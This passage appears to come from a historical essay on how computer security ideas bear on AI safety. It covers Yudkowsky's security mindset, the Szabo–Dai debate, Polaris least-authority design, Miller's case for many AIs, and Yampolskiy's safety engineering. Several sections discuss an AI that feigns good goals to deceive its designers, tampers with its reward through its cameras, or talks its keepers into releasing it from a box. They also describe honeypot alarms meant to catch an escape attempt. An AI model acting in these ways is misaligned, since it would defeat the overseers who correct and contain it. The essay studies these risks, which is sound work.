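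Yudkowsky then applied this to AI. He had once discussed with someone how to measure how fast an AI was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design should not depend on that guess. He said the system should stop itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. This would be safe whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond. Likewise, he said, it should use only methods that an operator has approved, so that safety does not depend on an operator saying no in time.

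On Arbital, the same reasoning leads to a test of whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its makers have built the wrong AI, even if it is currently too weak to do harm. Containing the AI may be a sensible precaution, but the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, because people should not expect to outwit something much more intelligent than they are. Arbital notes no strong analogue for this last rule in traditional computer security, where defenders cannot choose what attackers want.

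Yudkowsky said that the division into two skills was his own, but he thought security professionals already practised the deeper one. As evidence, he quoted a story from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies often sent email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A careful company could have worked out which replies were dangerous, but it would have been safer to use an address it controlled, which would have made that analysis unnecessary.

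He was less sure how to teach the deeper skill. Coral suggests writing down every factual assumption behind the belief that a system is safe, though she says this is "probably not going to work". She would replace "Nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope, with the assumptions that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, or about 10^15 equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The chance of a correct guess is then about 1 in 1,100. Coral also breaks down the trillion into numbers an engineer can check. If the system allows one guess per second on each connection, an attacker using 300,000 connections for a month gets about 780 billion guesses.

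The AI version does not get this far. Yudkowsky wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a statement that training can reach only networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill the programmers. He admitted that even this statement was not properly reduced. He also did not name the properties, which are the hard part, so the method identifies the missing knowledge but does not supply it.

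The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is about organisations. Amber has invested in a company that wants to send drones around poor countries to buy and sell goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, is not worried about people tricking the drones into handing over money, because he assumes nobody will program them to do that. Amber hopes Coral can give him a few tips. Coral replies that nobody can add security afterwards, and that the project needs a cofounder with the full security mindset, since an adviser would have to win an argument every time.

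She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If good advice multiplies his odds of success by five, the odds against him fall to 200,000 to 1, and his chance rises from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent. The same advice would raise a project's chance from 15 percent to about 47 percent, so it is worth much more to a project that is already fairly sound. The arithmetic is correct, but the case for giving up on Mr. Topaz depends on the million-to-one figure, which Yudkowsky made up.

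### A practitioner's version

*Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022), published in June 2022, made a longer comparison, drawing lessons for AI from elspood's work attacking and defending computer systems since September 2000. elspood used to ask programmers to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature, such as one in which somebody orders 2^64 + 1 items, or pays minus $100 and asks for a refund.

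One client had the same flaw every year, a form that let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Each time, the client added a filter against the latest attack, when the real fix was to encode whatever visitors typed so that browsers would treat it as text. The case illustrates Yudkowsky's distinction with a real company. elspood judged the client's approach less harshly than Coral might have, because the industry had needed many failures before most people understood the correct fix. AI researchers may not get many, since elspood thought the first real failure had a high chance of killing everybody.

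On teaching the mindset, elspood's experience falls between Schneier's hopes and Coral's despair. Most software engineers found it hard to learn, but one or two "champions" in a team greatly improved the team's chances. elspood found that the number of security defects in an organisation depended most reliably on how far its leaders supported security through incentives. One company threatened to fire developers who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. If this holds for AI, what managers reward may matter more than whether researchers have a rare mindset.

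elspood ended by arguing that people still cannot secure simple web applications, and should therefore expect "total annihilation" from a powerful AI that nobody has aligned. Twenty years of bugs are good evidence that new systems have flaws which their makers missed. They are much weaker evidence that a flaw in an AI would be fatal, and elspood admitted to having only intuition about how that would happen.

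### The dispute over the comparison

AI developers have a good deal of influence over what an AI wants, whereas a bank does not choose what burglars want. Critics of Yudkowsky built on this difference in 2023, when chatbots had become common. A filter that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn what gets through. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time will keep that rate, because the training process does not search for ways around the method. The attackers that chatbots do face are users who try to trick them into breaking their rules.

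The defenders replied that training is a search for a program that scores well, and that such a program may pursue goals its makers did not intend and, if it is intelligent, can also reason about the safeguards. The critics accepted that an AI with bad goals would be an adversary once it existed, but denied that the mere possibility of one makes training good AIs a contest with an opponent. The two sides disagree mostly about how often training would produce such an AI, and experience with passwords cannot settle that. Whether 99 percent is good enough also depends on the stakes, since even a single failure might be too many.

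The critics also argued that neural networks tolerate rough treatment. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network and often lose little performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole. The difference is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Coral's program also runs well on random inputs, but it has problems with inputs that somebody has searched for. A network that survives careless changes may still fail when somebody searches hard for a way to break it.

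A commenter on Arbital thought that the page conflated two worries. One is that an AI will achieve the goal people gave it and they will be unhappy with the result, as with AIXI. The other is that an AI trained for one goal will pursue a different one. The commenter found the first worry "pretty defensible" but thought that the page hardly argued for the second, at least as a problem that resembles security. The reply was that evolution selected people for having descendants but people ended up wanting other things, and that a capable AI with the wrong goal might deliberately behave as if it had the right one. That would resemble a security problem, because the AI would be deceiving its designer.

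Schneier's SmartWater trick shows that a fraud is possible, but not how many people will try it, which an insurer would want to know. A former security consultant who commented on Yudkowsky's dialogue described the mindset as attention to failure modes and trade-offs, and weighing trade-offs requires some idea of how likely each failure is. Yudkowsky answers that it is often better to remove a weakness than to estimate its danger. That is good advice when the fix is using a different email address, but less helpful when the fix might take years of research.

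A comment on Arbital applied this to MIRI's own priorities. It distinguished proposals for controlling AI that fail for plain reasons, such as making AI systems a hundred times as expensive, from those that look troubling only to someone with a security mindset. The commenter preferred to work on the plain failures first and become stricter later, and guessed that this would also have been right in the early days of cryptography. MIRI's reasons for the opposite order seemed to rest on forecasts of very fast AI progress, which the commenter found implausible. Those forecasts look more plausible after the progress of 2026 than they did then, though fast progress does not show which failures matter most.

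Security people guard against endless warnings with a hacker slogan, usually written "PoC || GTFO", which tells anyone reporting a flaw to show a working attack, a "proof of concept", or go away. In a March 2023 post listed on LessWrong's *security mindset* page, the user lc recommended this culture as a partial antidote to too much purely verbal argument about alignment. The rule is useful because people soon forget a warning that came to nothing but remember who dismissed a danger that turned out to be real, so listing every possible danger is safer for an expert's reputation. MIRI borrowed the habit of looking for flaws but did not usually require a working demonstration of them. It did ask its researchers for flaws that they could prove in a formal design, as Hay had done with AIXI, but such a proof is only as relevant as the design. Nobody can safely demonstrate a takeover by a superintelligence,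 though researchers can demonstrate smaller failures.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) made a related complaint about AI safety in general, that it had no standard argument to respond to and no single text that united the field. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand for empirical evidence alone many years before, but even if he had, that doesn't mean he answered it.

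Other critics said the advocates did not follow their own advice. Someone with a security mindset should distrust their own reasoning, but Coral gives odds of a million to one against a man she has never met. She also says that every part of a secure operating system that an attacker might reach, even indirectly, needs robust construction. The designers of the Qubes operating system found a way around much of this by running programs in separate compartments, so that security depends mainly on the small piece of software that keeps the compartments apart. That is arguably a very good example of deep security, and Coral did not think of it. Critics also brought up the institute's original plan to build a self-improving AI, made before Yudkowsky saw the danger. This counts against the idea that people either have the mindset or lack it, though Yudkowsky did not quite hold that view, since he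 thought talent varied and training helped a great deal.

Windows On Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) comes close to reversing Arbital's priorities. Two of its theses are that detection matters more than prevention, and that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance", not loving humanity. Security people would also recognise the emphasis on detection. Banks do not prevent all card fraud, so they look for it, cancel the card and refund the customer. But relying on detection works only if the first serious failure leaves somebody able to respond, so it probably depends on another of the six theses, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

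## Nick Szabo and Wei Dai on security versus Friendly AI

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist with interests in law and economics, wanted computer security to replace work on the goals of AI, whereas MIRI treated security as a source of good habits for the people doing that work. He thought that questions about a future machine's goals were too vague to answer. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had once planned his career around a similar belief, disagreed with him on LessWrong in 2012. Both had studied computer science at the University of Washington and designed digital money, so neither could blame the disagreement on ignorance of the other's field.

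### Cypherpunks who expected superintelligence

Some cypherpunks were also extropians, who hoped that technology would free people from limits such as ageing and death, and who often discussed superintelligence. One was Hal Finney, who had complained on the Extropians list about Joy's essay. Szabo and Dai each designed a form of digital money around 1998, and Finney later built a working system of digital tokens. Mark S. Miller, who worked on secure programming languages, belonged to the same circle. In the talk *How to be cypherpunk*, Benet says Miller came to believe that somebody was keeping the early papers on public-key cryptography from the public, so he tracked them down and photocopied them.

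Dai moved from the cypherpunks to LessWrong over about fifteen years. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists discussions he started on the cypherpunks list from 1994 to 1996, the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and LessWrong from 2009. His home page, *Wei Dai*, lists a protocol for anonymous communication along with his writing on AI safety.

Dai had connected the two subjects from the start. As a first-year student he read *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel by Vernor Vinge in which a hostile superintelligence called the Blight spreads across the galaxy, and he began to worry that AI would one day take over. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), he recalled thinking that he was not clever or hardworking enough for AI safety, and that plenty of better people would take it up. He took no AI courses and went into cryptography instead, to help "from the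 periphery" by making computer networks harder to attack.

The result was Crypto++, a library of ready-made code that programmers can use to add encryption to their own products. Dai released it in 1995 and believed it was the first general-purpose encryption library with open source code. He was recalling his motives many years later, but he had given much the same account in 2012, when worrying about AI did little for a cryptographer's reputation.

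### Szabo's argument from cryptography

Dai opened *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) with a quotation from Szabo. Szabo considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual tasks a person can, a "hopelessly vague" idea, and thought that talk of its "goals" treated software like a person. He thought the only useful questions were about computer security, particularly the security of property rights.

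Szabo's reason came from cryptography. A *one-way function*, such as the kind that protects stored passwords, is easy to compute but too hard for any practical computer to reverse. Szabo argued that if such functions exist, no machine, however intelligent, can break a cipher that relies on one. A cipher that uses the same 128-bit key to lock and unlock a message has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all, and adding one bit to the key would double that time. Intelligence helps only if there is a shortcut, and a one-way function by definition has none.

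The argument depends on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. A proof would also settle the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem with answers that are easy to check is also easy to solve). One commenter objected that a better algorithm or a powerful enough computer could reverse the functions that people actually use. The arithmetic above mostly rules out the powerful computer, but not the better algorithm. Even if one-way functions exist, the cipher in your phone may not use one.

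Szabo also promised safety from quantum computers, which requires a stronger assumption. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, and recovering them from the product is very hard for ordinary computers, but a large enough quantum computer could do it.

### Virus-safe computing

Breaking ciphers is only a small part of what a hostile machine might try. Szabo hoped for security against malicious software as strong as the security of a good cipher. With that, he wrote, it would not matter how smart the software was or what goals it had. He mentioned researchers he knew who believed in "virus-safe computing", and linked to a 2004 report, co-written by Miller, on Polaris, an experimental program from Hewlett-Packard (HP).

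On Windows XP, every program had all the permissions of the person who ran it. A word processor needs to open one letter, but it could also read your tax return and install a program that started with the computer. A virus inside the letter got the same powers. Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006), in *Polaris*, applied the *principle of least authority*, which means giving each program only the access its present task needs. Suppose a stranger emails you a letter that contains a malicious macro, a small program inside a document, and you double-click on it:

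1. Polaris copies the letter to a folder that belongs to a separate, restricted user account.
2. It starts the word processor in that account, which has no permission to read your other files.
3. A helper program copies your changes back to the original letter.
4. If you click "File Open", Polaris replaces the word processor's dialog box with its own. You see all your files, but the word processor gets only the one you pick.

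When the macro now tries to open your tax return, Windows blocks it. The macro can still ruin the letter, and in the 2006 test version it could also send the letter's contents to a competitor, because Polaris did not yet limit network access. You never have to say whether you trust the macro, because picking a file also gives permission to use it. About 25 people at HP tried the first version, and one executive used it for several days before the developers told him it was there.

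This example shows Szabo's idea at its best. Windows denies the macro access to the tax return because the account lacks permission, and a more intelligent macro would lack it too. But the refusal is only as reliable as Windows. In the "Shatter" attack, a program with few permissions sends messages to the windows of a program with many, and gets that program to act for it. *Shatter-proofing Windows*, which Close, Karp and Stiegler presented at the 2005 Black Hat conference, described a way to block this whole family of attacks. When the Polaris team used the fix, it exposed other bugs in Windows, and for a while people could paste pictures between programs but not text. *Cool Tech At RSA*, a post on the security practitioner Adam Shostack's site, called Polaris likely to be "a winner" but also referred readers to a discussion of gaps in its isolation.

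Finding gaps like these takes intelligence, so the software's intelligence does matter unless somebody closes them all. The letter can also just ask you to send the tax return.

### Why Dai gave up on defence

Dai once thought working on security was the best way to prepare for superintelligence. By 2012 he had changed his mind, partly because he thought the economics of security were very bad for defenders everywhere except in cryptography.

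Cryptography is unusual because a slightly longer key adds almost no work for the defender and doubles the attacker's work. By contrast, an ordinary program might have a hundred flaws that an attacker could use, of which a careful team finds and fixes 95. The attacker needs only one of the remaining five. If the team doubles its effort and fixes three more, the attacker can still get in through either of the last two.

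Dai found it strange that Szabo relied on a 2004 report about Windows XP, when in 2012 malicious software could easily infect the latest operating systems. He was also struck that OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which are security programs, had contained flaws that made the computers running them vulnerable. Two years later, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL strengthened this point. It let attackers read the memory of web servers, which could include their secret keys, without breaking any cipher.

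The Polaris example is weaker evidence than Dai suggested. HP had no plans to sell Polaris and few people ever ran it, but malicious software had not defeated it. The example shows that people do not install good defences, not that good defences are impossible. Still, Dai had written about the economics of security, and in economic terms a defence that nobody buys is not much better than one that fails.

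The meaning of "losing" is also unclear here. People bank and shop online with bearable losses, and Alan Cox had explained in 2005 that most attackers want to use computers, not destroy them. But Dai was asking whether people could defend their property against something smarter than they are, and the restraint of today's thieves gives little reassurance about that.

### Whether "secure" has a meaning without goals

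Dai's other reason was that nobody can fully define security without saying what people want. He imagined living in a fortress that no attacker could enter. A hostile AI sends him a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely convincing, and he gives up his own goals for the machine's. He still owns the fortress, but it is unclear whether he has kept his property rights. The AI might do the same to one of his robot servants, which would then serve the AI while believing it still served him. To say that Dai or the robot is no longer "secure", we have to say what each was trying to do before. Dai concluded that solving security completely was not very different from solving Friendliness.

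Some kinds of security need no such theory. Cryptographers often define a secure cipher by a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted and has to guess which it is. The cipher is secure if no practical attacker does noticeably better than chance. Neither this definition nor a requirement like "the word processor cannot read the tax return" refers to what anybody wants. Dai, who knew these definitions well, noted that a cipher could satisfy one and still let a thief get the information in a way its designer had not thought of.

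Dai's argument is strongest when the attack is on somebody's judgment. Even then, courts manage without a complete theory of human goals. A judge can cancel a contract that somebody signed because of a lie or improper pressure. The judge has to ask what the person would otherwise have wanted, which supports Dai, but a rough answer is usually enough. It is less clear whether a rough answer would be enough against a machine that could out-argue everybody in the courtroom.

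A commenter noticed that the fortress example also assumes people want to keep their current values. Someone who is happy for their values to change has less reason to care how that happens, and can reasonably care most about secure property and enforceable contracts. Many people seem to live roughly like this, leaving their options open, but people who are willing to change their minds have not necessarily agreed to let an enemy change them.

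Dai suggested that Friendly AI was an offensive approach to security, since it would "take over the world" instead of defending one person's part of it. Another commenter replied that such an AI would itself be a target, and would be friendly only until somebody worked out how to abuse it. Dai answered that it could find and fix bugs in its own hardware and software, but that mistakes in its values would be harder to deal with. He therefore thought nobody should attempt a Friendly AI until its builders had become more intelligent than people are now. The commenter still wanted checks and balances and AI for everybody, so that there would be no single prize to steal.

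### Szabo's answer

In a brief reply, Szabo now called computer security and law the two most important things to study, which is a weaker claim than saying that only security questions are useful. He wrote that no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with law, which millions of intelligent people had developed over more than a thousand years and tested every day against people with very different values.

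He also suggested replacing the word "goals" with *postconditions*, which are statements that must be true when a program finishes. If a program sorts a list of names, its postcondition might be that the names are in alphabetical order. An empty list would pass, so a better postcondition also requires that every name from the original list still be there. Szabo imagined a world in which computers always check postconditions, and other software ignores the output of any program that fails. Checking the sorted list doesn't require trusting the sorting program or understanding how it works.

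This is a good way to make a vague wish precise, but it does not avoid the problem that worried the Singularity Institute. The hospital AI could satisfy the postcondition "the list is shorter" by removing names from the waiting list. "Nobody leaves the list without treatment" is better, but the AI could give everybody an aspirin and count that as treatment. Somebody still has to write down what the hospital wants. A postcondition for the result also doesn't restrict what the program does along the way, such as taking over other computers to finish sooner.

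Szabo's complaint about vagueness had some merit, as the comments under Dai's post showed. One commenter thought that a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a score, was a perfectly clear model of an AI's goals. Others asked what it would score. If it scores what the AI's cameras show, the AI can get the highest score by putting a picture in front of them. If it scores the world itself, someone has to explain how the AI would know the world apart from its cameras and its own beliefs. A participant who took Friendly AI seriously admitted that the existing definitions were "hopelessly vague for the purpose of building a FAI".

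Dai replied that cryptographers had also started with competing definitions of "secure", some of which turned out to be wrong, and he asked why AI goals were more hopeless than cryptographic security had been in 1980. The comparison is a fair defence of working on a young subject. But cryptographers in 1980 had real ciphers to attack, whereas nobody in 2012 had an AGI, and Szabo had said that goals were worth studying only in actual algorithms or in mathematically well-defined classes of them.

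### Restraining the strong

The appeal to law drew more objections. A lawyer pointed out that law depends on police officers who do not care much about legal theory, and that it is full of "backdoors", namely legislators, who can undo almost any rule judges have made. Carl Shulman, who researched AI risk, agreed that contracts and property rights help to create wealth. But he noted that banks often outmanoeuvre their regulators, and that courts need the loyalty of the police and the army. "Restraining those who are much weaker is easier than restraining those who are strong," he wrote.

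Shulman thought civilian control of the military was a better comparison. An army could overthrow most governments, yet coups have become rarer in rich countries. He put this down more to changes in ideology and technology than to law. He thought that if people could easily enforce laws on AGI systems, the situation would be fairly manageable, even with machines that had alien and inhumane goals, but he doubted whether enforcement would be easy.

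Szabo could have answered that law restrains strong organisations all the time. A large company is much stronger than a customer who sues it, but it usually pays when it loses, because the police enforce the court's rulings and other companies would not help it resist. This works while strong organisations are divided and most of them want the legal system to continue. A world with many AIs might meet those conditions, but a world with one dominant AI would not.

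Neither man got far with this, because much of the thread was spent arguing about whether millions of lawyers had been as intelligent as Yudkowsky. One defender of Szabo eventually agreed that "millions" was too high. Szabo complained of careless reading and said he would stop posting there, though he came back to answer Dai. When asked whether AGI would arrive before specialised programs had taken over all the work it might do, he said there was too little evidence to distinguish the probability from an arbitrarily low one. He refused to give odds that security against malicious software would become as strong as a good cipher, but said it was at least a clear goal, for which people could gather evidence.

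One commenter made the most practical suggestion, which was that security people work on the "box" in which a laboratory might keep an AI. Researchers would probably talk to the AI through a terminal program written in C, a language in which it is easy to make dangerous mistakes. The commenter also proposed fake network connections with alarms that would detect an AI trying to escape. Researchers could build such a trap without settling what goals are, though a very intelligent AI might recognise it.

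### Miller's case for many AIs

Miller later set out a position close to Szabo's in much more detail with Peterson and Duettmann, two colleagues at the Foresight Institute. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written in 2017 or soon after, they regard trustworthy computer security as a precondition for reducing the risks from AI, and they distrust any solution that depends on one central authority.

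Their argument for putting security first is good. Even if somebody keeps the first AGI in a perfect box, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and other people will build their own and let them out. Then only the rules that other computers enforce will limit these machines, and those rules will hold only if the computers enforcing them are secure.

They thought engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, and that the obstacle was getting anybody to use them. Trillions of dollars' worth of software runs on foundations that nobody can make secure. Small companies copy the bad habits of large ones because thieves go after the large ones first, and once they have grown, they can afford to manage their weaknesses without fixing them. They reckoned that most people will not adopt a security mechanism that costs even 3 percent more than an insecure one.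 They did not expect a disaster to change this, since frightened organisations fall back on "best practices" that have already failed. Dai had much the same view of the economics, but they hoped to get round the problem by growing secure systems inside the existing ones until the old ones became unnecessary.

Peterson and colleagues also gave a more careful version of Szabo's claim that intelligence does not matter. They wrote that to the extent a system is formally secure, its security does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is. Their example was seL4, the core of an operating system, with a machine-checked proof of its security. The proof holds only if the hardware behaves as its designers described, and they admitted that a manufacturer might have built in a trap door. They sketched a processor that would be hard to tamper with, but it would run at least ten times slower than an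 ordinary one, so by their own 3 percent rule hardly anyone would buy it.

Their other hope was Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs and agree on the results. Its programs are called smart contracts, a term Szabo coined. They expected only very secure systems of this kind to survive, because thieves attack them constantly and the victims cannot get their money back. But they thought Ethereum's users set a terrible precedent in 2016. Somebody had used a flaw in a contract called The DAO to take about $60 million, and the users then created a new version of the system in which the theft had not happened. The episode also illustrates Dai's point about goals. The contract had run exactly as its programmers wrote it, so people could call the result a theft only by referring to what the contract was meant to do.

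Miller and his co-authors opposed the plan of giving one superintelligence the right goals. They saw it as a search for the perfect dictator that made safety depend on resolving open questions of moral philosophy. They preferred many AIs serving many different people, with none able to dominate. Their model was the United States constitution, whose writers had tried to prevent tyranny without agreeing on an ideal society. They argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence, and that it serves people fairly well because most dealings within it are voluntary.

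They also argued that anyone who can control the first AGI should use that control to spread the technology widely instead of giving the machine a grand goal. This avoids having to decide what everybody wants, but controlling the machine is still difficult, since even getting an AI to reliably refrain from taking over is a considerable achievement.

The voluntary dealings are a weak point too, because people benefit from trade only if they have something to offer, and AGI would make human skills nearly worthless. The authors recognized this and proposed "Inheritance Day", an idea from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, on which everybody alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of each share would stay in trust at first, because few people have experience managing such resources. Shulman's objection applies here, since owning a distant asteroid is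 worth something only if much stronger machines respect the owner's claim.

The authors could not rule out that a confined AI would talk its keepers into letting it out, but they found it implausible that the keepers would be that gullible. They suggested experiments to test this.

### Dai in November 2025

Dai returned to these questions in three posts in November 2025. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists problems in AI risk that he had tried to make clearer to other people. They include AI manipulation of humans, which the fortress example also concerned, "provable" safety (the quotation marks are his), and the likely advantage of attackers. He thought this advantage reduced the value of "defense accelerationism", the policy of speeding up technologies that help defenders. A few days earlier he had described Crypto++ as an early case of that policy, so he was doubting the plan that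 had taken him into cryptography. The list gives only headings and links, so it mainly shows what he still believed and adds little to the argument.

Dai also disagreed with people who, like Miller, wanted to spread AI power widely. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* argued that concentrated power works against morality, and that AI companies race because they might gain enormous power. Dai replied that many small holders of AI power would still have to compete in markets, so the pressure to cut corners would remain. He thought governments would have to override markets with regulations, international agreements or bans. The two were worried about different failures. Checks and balances are a remedy for a tyrant, but they do little to stop a race in which no competitor can risk slowing down, even if all of them would like to.

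Dai mainly learned from cryptography to distrust his own ideas. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* begins with a story from his internship in the cryptography department of a large software company. Someone elsewhere in the company had invented a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should look random to anyone without the secret key, and was so confident in it that he refused to use a standard one. Dai quickly found a way to predict the output, though he had no experience with this kind of code-breaking, and the inventor gave up. Cryptographers have so many experiences like this that "don't roll your own crypto" is part of their culture.

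Dai wanted the same caution about metaethics, the study of what values are. He thought people could keep having new ideas but should not build powerful AI that depends on one. He saw two reasons why this advice would be harder to follow in philosophy than in cryptography. An attack on a cipher either works or fails, while a philosopher whose theory leads to a strange conclusion can always accept the conclusion and keep the theory. And a programmer who gives up a homemade cipher can use a standard one, but philosophy has no standard theory.

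When a commenter asked what people should do instead, Dai suggested designs that would turn out acceptably under every plausible view of ethics. If that proved too hard, he suggested telling company leaders and governments so and supporting a pause in AI development. Szabo, by contrast, thought such questions hopeless and wanted to get on with the security work. Yet both men advised engineers not to rely on newly invented philosophy.

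### How far cryptography can be trusted

Szabo and Dai both took good ciphers as the standard for security, but they disagreed about whether other software could ever be as secure. The value of that standard depends on whether the condition in Szabo's "if" holds, and on what a better algorithm could do.

3-SAT, for example, is a logic puzzle in which a computer must set each of *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a long list of conditions. There are 2^n possible combinations.

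The puzzle matters to cryptography because a computer can translate the search for a secret key into it, so a fast enough method for 3-SAT would break the cipher. But the puzzle has to describe every step of the cipher, so it has far more variables than the key has bits. Suppose a 128-bit key gives a puzzle with 10,000 variables, and a method solves it in 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, where n is the number of variables. That is about 2^750 steps, while trying every key takes 2^128. A method can therefore be much faster than trying every choice in the puzzle and still be useless to a code-breaker, so one-way functions could exist even if such a method did.

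Szabo set a separate condition for public-key cryptography, which he wrote would be safe if "NP-hard" systems existed, meaning systems at least as hard to break as the hardest problems in NP. This condition was too weak even in theory, because an NP-hard problem can be very difficult in some cases but easy in the cases that a cipher uses. Ralph Merkle, who proposed the Broadcast Architecture for controlling replicators, had helped design a system around an NP-hard problem in the 1970s, and Adi Shamir broke it a few years later because the cases it used were easy.

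The systems now replacing older public-key cryptography mostly use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has shown that breaking these systems is NP-hard. NIST, the American standards agency, published its first lattice-based standards in August 2024.

Szabo's condition therefore gives people little practical protection, since they have to use the systems that exist. Organisations will also need years to move to the new standards. Until they finish, they will have the problem that Miller and his co-authors described, in which better security exists but most people have not installed it.

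## Roman Yampolskiy, a security academic who took up AI safety

Roman Yampolskiy, who directed the Cybersecurity Lab at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, began writing academic papers around 2011 on questions similar to those Szabo and Dai had argued about in the comments on a blog post. He kept up his security work, so he comes closest of anyone in this history to belonging to both the security and AI safety communities.

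### From poker bots to superintelligence

Yampolskiy finished a doctorate in 2008 on behavioural biometrics, which means recognising people by how they act instead of by a face or a fingerprint. He then looked for ways to spot poker bots from their play, as he recalled in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds* (2018). Online poker rooms were full of programs posing as players, and he had "a few running" himself. Such detection works only while bots play differently from people. He wondered whether defenders could keep up as the bots improved, and that led him to AGI and superintelligence.

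Yampolskiy spoke to varied audiences about both cybersecurity and AI. According to the University of Louisville's *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D*, he discussed current cybersecurity research at an engineering school symposium in November 2013, gave a keynote on AGI at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in March 2014, and surveyed safety proposals for a LessWrong meetup at Google's Tel Aviv offices that May. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveys the same field. The academy's physics journal received it a month after the keynote and published it that December. Kaj Sotala worked with MIRI, where Yampolskiy had been a visiting fellow by the time of *Roman Yampolskiy* (Danaylov, 2013), an interview for a blog about the singularity.

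Yampolskiy's publication list at the University of Louisville has a 2014 paper on encrypting pictures next to one on the security of an AI's utility function, which scores each possible outcome. The second subject shows what a security background could add. If an AI picks whichever outcome scores highest, and somebody changes a plus sign in the function to a minus, the AI will work towards whatever its makers most wanted to avoid. Unlike most of MIRI's examples, this one involves an attacker, and choosing the AI's goals perfectly would not prevent the attack.

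Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that security was "fundamental" to his work on AI and gave him most of his tools. The new part for him was having to defend against the systems themselves as well as against people. He thought many colleagues who came from philosophy, economics or political science lacked the training to recognize a computer science problem.

### Engineering instead of machine ethics

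Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines moral rules or judgment. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2011), Yampolskiy called the attempt to let machines make ethical decisions misguided. He proposed a science of safety engineering instead, and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves.

He expanded the paper with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, complained that most writers on machine ethics only argued about which existing school of ethics to install. They thought every version of the project had a flaw:

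- A superintelligence could find its way around any fixed rules, including Asimov's laws.
- A machine that always predicted people's answers to moral questions would have shown that it could predict, and nothing about whether it would act on the answers.
- A machine that behaved as people do would copy their mistakes, including things that people themselves think are wrong.
- A machine that worked out its own ethics might reach a conclusion nobody could accept. In the podcast, Yampolskiy gave the example of an AI that decides the best way to prevent human suffering is to have no humans.

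These are good objections, but the engineers still face the philosophers' problem. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted an AI that maximises what people value. They said it must consider all human values together, because a machine that maximised happiness alone might wire everybody's brain to an electrical supply. As with Szabo's postconditions, somebody has to write that specification, and the ethicists were arguing about what it should contain. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Yampolskiy for the podcast, similarly pointed out that even a perfectly obedient machine carries out the ethics of whoever gives it orders. Yampolskiy replied that he had no solution and was pointing out problems so that people would not commit too heavily to one approach.

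In the 2011 abstract, Yampolskiy asks only for machines that can prove they are safe, while in the later version he and Fox ask for "human-friendly values that they provably retain". This change brings his proposal close to Friendly AI. MIRI may also have borrowed from Yampolskiy, since it was using the phrase "AGI safety engineering" by August 2014.

Yampolskiy and Fox called it their grand challenge to keep an AI safe through thousands of rounds of self-improvement. Some arithmetic shows why they preferred proof to testing. If each redesign has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the AI safe, the chance that it is still safe after 1,000 redesigns is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. After 5,000 it is below 1 percent. A 99 percent chance of safety after 1,000 redesigns requires a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per redesign, and no plausible amount of testing would establish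 that for a machine more intelligent than its testers.

*Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to proof. To trust a successor, an AI would have to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the AI needs the general principle "if these rules prove a statement, the statement is true". Löb showed that a system of rules can prove this about a particular statement only if it can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove the principle for every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So the AI cannot fully vouch for a successor that reasons as well as it does, at least by this route. Yampolskiy and Fox took some comfort from the fact that an AI would have reason to preserve its own goals, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it has given up, but this helps only if the goals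 were right to begin with.

Until somebody met the challenge, they wanted boards of experts to review AI research, much as universities review medical experiments. Work on narrow AI, such as sorting mail, could go ahead, while work that might lead to AGI would face anything from supervision to a ban. On LessWrong, somebody asked Yampolskiy whether such review was needed yet and where the line between narrow AI and AGI was. He answered that it would be too late once everyone could see how to build an AGI, and that a system was narrow if nobody could move it to a new kind of task without redesigning it. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could not learn to sort mail no matter how many demonstrations it was given. He thought narrow systems could provide most of the benefits people wanted from AI. His test was usable at the time, but the chatbots of the 2020s don't count as narrow under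 it, since one model can write a program, translate a letter and explain a tax form. He said that giving up AGI research altogether, which was close to Joy's remedy, would be desirable, but he did not think anyone could carry it out.

### Confinement and defence in depth

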